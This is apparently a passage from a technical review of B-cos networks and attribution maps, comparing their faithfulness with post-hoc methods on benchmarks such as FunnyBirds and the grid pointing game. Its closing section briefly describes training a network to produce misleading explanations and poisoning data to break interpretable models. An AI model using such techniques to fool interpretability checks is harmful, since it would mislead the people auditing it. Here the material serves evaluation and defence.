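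At both depths, participants found FaCT's concepts far more interpretable than the channels. This is good evidence for the autoencoder, because both sets of concepts had exact maps and the selection was random. The study is also much larger than the one on B-cos language models.

The pixel maps also raised the ratings, by about 0.5 points on average for early concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show four examples of much larger gains, including a concept that responds to backgrounds, which rose from 2.0 to 5.0, and one for upward curves, which rose from 1.8 to 4.3. Without a map, a person looking at ten unrelated photographs is unlikely to notice that they all contain the same kind of curve.

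However, these four had the largest gains, and the chart of the gains covers only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without maps. About four people answered each question, so some concepts got low ratings partly by chance and would have scored higher with another group even without maps. The average gain over all concepts may be smaller than the gains in the chart.

For late-layer concepts, the C²-score agreed fairly well with the participants' ratings. Its ranking correlated positively with the ratings of each of the 38 participants, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them. The researchers did not report this check for early layers, where concepts are colours and curves rather than objects.

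Some concepts still got low ratings, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues leave open whether a model without them could be as accurate. The study tested only whether a concept looked coherent, not whether it helped people predict or correct the model's mistakes.

### A basketball game labelled "volleyball"

The model mistook a photograph of a basketball game for volleyball, with a logit of 3.7 for "volleyball" and 3.0 for "basketball". The pixel maps for the two classes do not make it clear why. The concepts show that the ball, the jerseys, and the players' shirts and limbs counted towards both classes, while two other concepts each supported only one.

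The shared concepts explain why both logits were high, but not why "volleyball" scored higher. To explain that, a reader would have to subtract each concept's contribution to one class from its contribution to the other. The explanation might still involve many concepts, since none of the six shown accounted for more than 15% of the positive contributions to either class.

The names also need care because they are interpretations, even though the contributions are exact. An automatic method labelled the first two concepts "balls" and "jerseys", but it labelled the shirts "rugby" and the limbs "flexible", and these were the best of three suggestions for each.

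### Matching parts to training images

Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025), in *COMiX*, explain a prediction by pointing to similar parts of training images. They use the last-layer features of a B-cos network as concepts, without an autoencoder. COMiX classifies a new image in four steps:

1. It finds the training image whose features are closest overall and takes its label as a provisional answer.
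2. It selects the features that carry the most information about that class.
3. For each selected feature, it finds the training images with the closest values, and each of these votes for its own label.
4. It predicts the label with the most votes.

The user sees the new image beside the matched ones, with the B-cos map of the shared feature drawn on each. For example, the model matched a photograph of a Bombay cat to seven Bombay cats and one boxer dog. *SIC* (2025) also combines B-cos networks with classification by similarity to training examples.

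The table compares COMiX with the B-cos vision transformer that supplies its features. The middle column shows the accuracy of an ordinary nearest-neighbour vote that uses all the features at once.

| Dataset | B-cos (%) | Nearest neighbours (%) | COMiX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.8 | 75.2 | 74.3 |
| CUB (birds) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 74.1 |
| Oxford Pets | 89.3 | 89.2 | 87.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 86.5 | 88.0 | 86.8 |
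| CIFAR-10 | 93.1 | 93.3 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.1 | 74.2 | 76.4 |

COMiX loses 3.5 points on ImageNet and 5.1 on the bird dataset, but improves slightly on two others. On the bird dataset, the nearest-neighbour vote loses almost nothing, so nearly all of the drop comes from voting feature by feature. With convolutional networks, COMiX loses at most 0.5 points on the same dataset.

Sivaprasad and colleagues report that COMiX's maps scored 49% higher than those of the best earlier method on a test that adds the most important pixels first. On the companion test, which removes them, COMiX had the worst score of the seven methods. The other methods' scores came from an earlier publication, so neither result is a controlled comparison.

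Two images can also match on a feature for different reasons, since the model compares only one number per feature. FaCT's results make this a real concern, because B-cos channels had low consistency scores and participants found them hard to interpret. But those channels were selected at random, and the ones COMiX picks for a class may be clearer.

The matches leave out part of the decision as well. The provisional label determines which features vote, and the model chooses that label using all the features, which the user never sees. Sivaprasad and colleagues list the provisional label as a limitation. They also prove that images with the same explanation get the same prediction, but only if every vote agrees with the provisional label. In their own example, the boxer dog's vote disagrees with it. Soria and Chihani (2026), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*,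 found that networks that use stored examples to explain their predictions can give the same explanation for different predictions.

COMiX has a practical advantage over FaCT because a user can replace the training images with a trusted collection, such as a hospital's own confirmed cases. The network may not need retraining. When Sivaprasad and colleagues used features learned only on ImageNet to match images from five other datasets, accuracy was 1.2 to 4.1 points lower than with features fine-tuned on each dataset.

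## What an exact map does and does not guarantee

Arya and colleagues call B-cos explanations "faithful by design", and Böhle and colleagues write that W(x) faithfully summarises the whole computation. A reader could take this to mean any of three things:

1. The contributions add up to the output.
2. The map shows which parts of the input the network uses.
3. The map predicts how the output would change if the input changed.

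The design guarantees only that the map reproduces the network's output exactly, and only if nothing outside the map adds to that output. Networks with bias terms and vision transformers with positional embeddings don't meet this condition. Whether the map also shows what the network uses, or predicts the effect of a change, depends on the trained network and has to be tested.

One small part of the second claim does hold by construction. If a pixel cannot influence a class score, its contribution to that score is zero. Böhle's thesis describes a test based on this fact. The test prevents the network from using certain regions of an image, so an explanation that attributes anything to those regions must be wrong. Several popular post-hoc methods failed this test. An exact map has to pass it, but a pixel with a contribution of zero may still affect the score.

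### Many complete maps for one output

The B-cos unit from earlier, with weights (1, 0) and B = 2, returns 1.8 for the input (3, 4). The table compares the contribution map with two other ways of dividing this output, and with the effect of setting one entry to zero. An entry's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, taken over every order in which the entries could be added.

| | First entry | Second entry | Sum |
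|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution map | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Gradient times input | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.80 |
| Shapley value | 2.40 | −0.60 | 1.80 |
| Actual drop when the entry is deleted | 1.80 | −1.20 | 0.60 |

The contribution map gives the exact effect of deleting the first entry but the wrong effect for the second, whose deletion raises the output to 3. Gradient times input gives the wrong effect for the first entry and a nearly correct one for the second.

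No complete map could predict the effects of both deletions correctly, because the correct values add up to 0.6 and a complete map must add up to 1.8. The mismatch arises because the effect of one entry depends on the other. This is true almost everywhere in a deep network, so one heatmap usually can't both add up to the output and predict the effect of every deletion.

There are also infinitely many complete maps for each input. The vector (4, −3) is perpendicular to the input (3, 4), so adding any multiple of it to the weights leaves the output at 1.8. Starting from the effective weights (0.6, 0), adding 0.05 times this vector gives weights that, multiplied by the inputs, equal the Shapley values. Adding 0.096 times the vector gives the gradient.

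An appendix to *SIC* argues that B-cos maps satisfy standard attribution axioms because W(x) is "effectively fixed" while one explains a single input. One of these axioms, implementation invariance, requires two models that compute the same function to get the same explanation. Dynamic-linear maps do not have this property in general. To compute x₁x₂, one network could use x₂ as the weight on x₁, and another could use x₁ as the weight on x₂. At (2, 3), the input contributions are (6, 0) in the first network and (0, 6) in the second, although both networks give the same output for every input. Each explanation is good once its weights are fixed, but the two explanations differ because different weights are fixed in each network.

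### What the fixed factors leave out

The unit's output is its cosine times its linear output, 0.6 × 3. The contribution map treats the 0.6 as a constant. The gradient doesn't, and the product rule shows what this adds:

gradient = 0.6 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.128, −0.096)

The last bracket is the gradient of the cosine. Multiplying each part by the input gives

(2.95, −1.15) = (1.80, 0) + (1.15, −1.15)

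The final pair is the effect of each entry on the scaling factor. The contribution map omits this pair, but the total stays the same because the two numbers add up to zero.

This is no coincidence. The gradient times the input, summed over all entries, is the rate at which the output changes as the whole input is scaled up:

sum of gradient × input = rate of change of f(s × x) at s = 1

This rate equals the output for a bias-free B-cos unit because the unit's output scales in proportion to its input. Both decompositions of the 1.8 therefore add up to the full output. The rate is zero for any function that ignores the scale of its input, such as a cosine. Checking that the contributions add up therefore cannot show whether an explanation has accounted for the choice of the scaling factors.

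Attention has the same gap. Suppose patch C of an image draws on patches A and B, whose values are 1 and 0. The query from C produces scores of 2.2 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The output is 0.9, and the map credits all of it to A and none to C, even though C's query determined A's weight. If C were blank, its query would be zero, both weights would be 0.5 and the output would drop to 0.5.

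Sometimes this omission is harmless. Someone who wants to know where the evidence for "dog" lies may not care why the network attended to the dog. But if a network attends to a dog only because there is a leash in the picture, the leash is part of the reason for the prediction, and the map could leave it out entirely. Self-explaining networks addressed this gap with a gradient penalty that pushed the coefficients towards the gradient, but B-cos networks have no such penalty.

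### Does alignment settle the choice?

The designers reply that W(x) is special among the complete maps because training aligns its rows with patterns that matter for the task.

There is something to this, and one can calculate how much for a single unit. The difference between the gradient and the effective weights, relative to the length of those weights, is

(B − 1) × sin(angle between weights and input)

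If the weights point exactly along the input, the difference is zero, and the two explanations agree. At B = 2 and an angle of 10°, the difference is 17%. In the example above, with an angle of 53°, it is 80%.

Good alignment also makes the map better at ranking the effects of deletions. For example, the weights (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the input (3, 4), so the output is 5 and the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2. Deleting the first entry lowers the output by 2.44, and deleting the second lowers it by 3.92. The map underestimates both effects but ranks them correctly, as it does for any perfectly aligned unit.

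Trained networks are far from perfect alignment, though. The large constants that Böhle and colleagues needed to keep the signal from vanishing suggest that typical cosines are low. At a cosine of 0.3 and B = 2, the difference between the gradient and the effective weights is 95%. A larger B increases the pressure towards alignment, but it also increases this difference at any given angle. At B = 1, the gradient and the effective weights are identical, but there is no pressure towards alignment.

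The best evidence for the reply comes from comparing both explanations on the same network. On a B-cos ResNet-152 and a B-cos DenseNet-201, the contribution maps localised classes far better than Input×Gradient did. For B-cos BERT, Wang and colleagues found that removing the words with the largest contributions reduced the model's confidence more than removing the words Input×Gradient ranked highest. The text result is more relevant because it tests what happens when the input changes. So alignment seems to make W(x) a better choice than the gradient, but this doesn't show that W(x) is right.

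### Removing parts from synthetic birds

The most useful independent tests come from *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), a study from the Technical University of Darmstadt. It uses computer-drawn cartoon birds of 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Because the birds are drawn by computer, the researchers could remove a beak cleanly instead of covering it with a grey square. They also included birds with missing parts in the training images, since a network that had never seen a bird without a beak might change its answer for that reason alone.

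For each of 500 test images, they removed the parts one at a time and recorded how far the score for the correct class fell. They ranked the parts by this drop and compared the result with the explanation's ranking, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. If the explanation swaps the second and third of five parts and gets the rest right, the correlation is 0.9.

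The table includes three further tests. One removes the parts the explanation marks as important and checks whether the prediction changes. Another keeps only those parts and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The third uses two other species that each share two different parts with the bird, and checks whether the explanation for each species highlights the parts it shares. The published correlation scores run from 0 to 1, and the table converts them back to ordinary correlations.

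| Explanation | Network | Rank correlation | Prediction changes without marked parts (%) | Prediction stays with only marked parts (%) | Right parts for other species (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos map | B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 94 | 88 | 89 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 88 | 94 | 98 |
| Input×Gradient | ResNet-50 | 0.08 | 53 | 61 | 80 |
| GradCAM | VGG-16 | 0.50 | 93 | 97 | 93 |
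| RISE | ViT-B/16 | 0.58 | 70 | 71 | 75 |
| BagNet map | BagNet | 0.52 | 91 | 98 | 99 |

The B-cos map ranked the parts better than any post-hoc method did on the ordinary ResNet-50. But GradCAM on VGG-16 and RISE on a vision transformer did better than the B-cos map, so architecture mattered at least as much as the B-cos design. Integrated Gradients beat the B-cos map by 9 points on the test with other species, but loses to it by more than 60 points in the grid pointing game, which is also meant to measure whether a map distinguishes classes.

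Hesse and colleagues also combine their tests into an overall score. The B-cos map got 0.82 and Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 got 0.81. This difference means little, because the overall score changed by up to 0.04 when they retrained six combinations of network and explanation method. The difference in rank correlation, however, is larger than the variation between training runs.

The B-cos network had an accuracy of 96%, compared with 100% for the ResNet-50, and it relied more on the background. Removing a background object lowered its score for the correct class by at least 5% in 13% of cases. A drop that large almost never happened with the ResNet-50.

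Every method that Hesse and colleagues tested ranked the parts poorly. They suggest that existing methods may be bad at ranking, or that one number per region may be too simple to describe a real network. The two-entry example supports the second explanation, because even the best possible complete map fails there.

### Blanking out patches of photographs

A year later, the same researchers ran a similar test on ImageNet photographs in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They divided each photograph into 16 patches, blanked out one patch at a time, and recorded the drop in the logit for the correct class. They then computed the rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each patch.

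Real photographs don't have missing squares, so they first fine-tuned every network for 30 epochs with one randomly placed patch blanked out in half of the training images. This matches the mix of whole and altered images in the test. Because the placement is random, it carries no information about the class. Fine-tuning changed accuracy only slightly. The B-cos ResNet-50 went from 75.9% to 75.8%, and the ordinary one from 76.1% to 76.9%.

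| Explanation | Network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos map | B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.314 |
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline | ResNet-50 | 0.255 |
| GradCAM | ResNet-50 | 0.236 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | ResNet-50 | 0.196 |
| Input×Gradient | ResNet-50 | 0.070 |
| BagNet map | BagNet-33 | 0.797 |

The B-cos map's correlation of 0.314 beats the best post-hoc method on the ordinary ResNet-50, but it is still low. The contributions of the 16 patches are only a weak guide to which patch's removal would affect the network most. The same kind of B-cos network scores 90% in the grid pointing game, against about 27% for Integrated Gradients on the ordinary ResNet-50, so a map can evidently localise well and still rank the patches poorly.

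Part of the advantage may come from the network itself, as in many comparisons of B-cos maps with post-hoc methods. The researchers did not apply the post-hoc methods to the B-cos network. But they found that removing normalisation layers and biases from an ordinary ResNet-50 improved the scores of almost all methods, and a B-cos network also has no biases.

The scores also depend on fine-tuning. GradCAM scored 0.342 on the ordinary ResNet-50 without fine-tuning, which is higher than the B-cos map's score with it. There is no score for the B-cos map without fine-tuning. The B-cos network also seems to have adapted less to blank patches. When the researchers blanked out the most damaging patch in each image, fine-tuning raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 41.9% to 54.0%, but the B-cos network's only from 34.1% to 38.3%. The B-cos network may rely more on single patches, or blank patches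 may still disrupt its predictions, which would make the test less reliable for B-cos than for the others.

BagNet's score of 0.797 is the most instructive in the table. A BagNet computes class scores from small regions of the image, here 33 × 33 pixels, and combines them linearly. Blanking out one patch leaves the evidence from distant regions unchanged, so a patch's contribution is almost the same as the effect of deleting it. This nearly removes the conflict between adding up to the output and predicting deletions. However, a BagNet cannot use the relation between distant parts of a picture. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was 68.4%, about 7 points below the B-cos network's.

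A low score doesn't prove that a map is wrong, because deleting single patches is an imperfect way to measure importance. Suppose a network recognises a bus by its wheels and needs only one of them. Its prediction changes only if both wheels are deleted. A map that marks both as important is sensible, but it scores lower because deleting either wheel alone has no effect. The researchers acknowledge that their test treats each patch as if it acted alone.

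The test is also too coarse to check pixel-level detail, which is much of the appeal of B-cos maps. With 64 patches instead of 16, the scores of most methods fell to between 0 and 0.06, too low to tell them apart.

### Identical predictions, different maps

The maps also depend on a training choice that barely affects the predictions. *How to Probe* found that switching the last layer's loss from ordinary to binary cross-entropy improved the maps of several versions of ResNet-50 as much as those of vision transformers.

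| Pretraining | B-cos map: cross-entropy (%) | B-cos map: binary (%) | LRP on ordinary network: cross-entropy (%) | LRP on ordinary network: binary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 48 | 81 | 50 | 80 |
| BYOL | 43 | 71 | 48 | 66 |
| DINO | 43 | 80 | 52 | 92 |

Changing the loss used to train one layer shifted the B-cos maps' scores in the grid pointing game by 28 to 37 points, far more than changing the pretraining method did. With DINO pretraining and binary cross-entropy loss, a post-hoc method on an ordinary network scored 12 points higher than the B-cos map did on a B-cos network.

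This again happens because ordinary cross-entropy is unaffected by evidence shared by all classes. Suppose a photograph of a bighorn sheep gives the features "horns" = 3 and "grass" = 4. One layer has the weights (2, 0) for "bighorn" and (0, 0) for "bus". A second layer adds (−1.5, 2) to the weights of both classes.

| | Horns | Grass | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, "bighorn" | 6 | 0 | 6 |
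| First layer, "bus" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer, "bighorn" | 1.5 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Second layer, "bus" | −4.5 | 8 | 3.5 |

"Bighorn" leads by 6 in both layers, so both give the same probabilities and loss. But the first map attributes the decision to the horns, and the second attributes most of it to the grass. The researchers built two such layers for a real network and explained them with LRP. The layers made identical predictions for every image, but one map scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%.

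Binary cross-entropy would heavily penalise the second layer, whose logit of 3.5 for "bus" means a probability of 97%.

Even so, the B-cos maps of a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy correctly describe its logits. They mislead only a reader who wants to know why the network chose one class over another. That reader can subtract the map for "bus" from the map for "bighorn", which gives 6 for the horns and 0 for the grass with either layer. For a classifier trained this way, such a difference map seems like the better explanation to show people, because the loss determines only the differences between logits.

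Binary cross-entropy also made most explanations more compact. Predictions were more stable when the researchers deleted the pixels with the lowest importance in the maps, so the improvement extends beyond localisation.

The number of layers on top also matters. When the researchers replaced the single layer on a frozen ordinary DINO network with three B-cos layers, Integrated Gradients improved from 70% to 89% in the grid pointing game and accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.1%. By contrast, extra conventional layers lowered the localisation scores on ImageNet. This is good evidence that B-cos layers help a network separate the features of different classes, even when another method, such as Integrated Gradients, produces the heatmap.

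### What the grid pointing game can show

Much of the case for B-cos networks rests on the grid pointing game, which cannot test a map's fine detail or its completeness. The score would stay the same if all the credit in a map for "boat" moved from the boat to the sky above it, within the same cell, or if every value in the map were doubled.

The game can expose a map that fails to distinguish between classes, as it did with attention rollout. *How to Probe* defends the game as an approximate check on correctness, because the evidence for a class should come mostly from the image of that class. This is reasonable if the network processes each cell much as it would process the image alone.

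That assumption can fail, particularly for transformers. Böhle and colleagues also point out that the game penalises small contributions from the wrong cells, even though these may be faithful to the model.

A high score is best read as meaning both that the network bases each class score mostly on features specific to that class and that the map reflects this. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether the network would still recognise the boat without its sail. To find out, a developer has to remove the sail and run the network again.

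### Stability and manipulation

An explanation can also be fragile, as the B-cos maps were when Rio-Torto and colleagues tested them on slightly altered chest X-rays. This is consistent with the mathematics, because a small change to the input changes every cosine and therefore every layer's matrix. Completeness holds both before and after the input changes, so it doesn't limit how much the map can change.

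However, when Böhle and colleagues drew the maps of several B-cos architectures for the same photographs, the maps generally highlighted the same regions. They also differed in ways that matched the architectures, such as sparser maps from vision transformers, which the researchers take as a sign of faithfulness. This evidence is weak, because alignment pushes the weights of every such network towards the same object.

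A more serious worry is that someone could train a network to give misleading explanations. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes an experiment in which an extra term in the training loss pushed the gradients towards an arbitrary block of pixels in the top left corner. Classification accuracy stayed the same, but the gradient-based explanations became much worse. The maps from SmoothGrad and GradCAM also became unreadable, although the extra term targeted only the gradients.

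An exact map can still be manipulated. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient is the per-input map, so manipulating the gradient manipulates an exact and complete explanation. Alignment pressure might make a B-cos network harder to manipulate, but the networks that drew a shared constant from the edges of photographs had already learned a milder form of this manipulation by accident, and a developer could encourage it deliberately.

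*Birds look like cars* (2025) reviews attacks on other models designed to be interpretable. Simple adversarial images and poisoned training data broke ProtoPNet, which explains a prediction by comparing parts of an image with stored examples. Researchers have also attacked concept bottleneck models, which predict a list of named concepts before they predict the class. It is still an open question how well B-cos maps would withstand a deliberate attack. The question matters most when the person who trains the model would benefit from a reassuring explanation.
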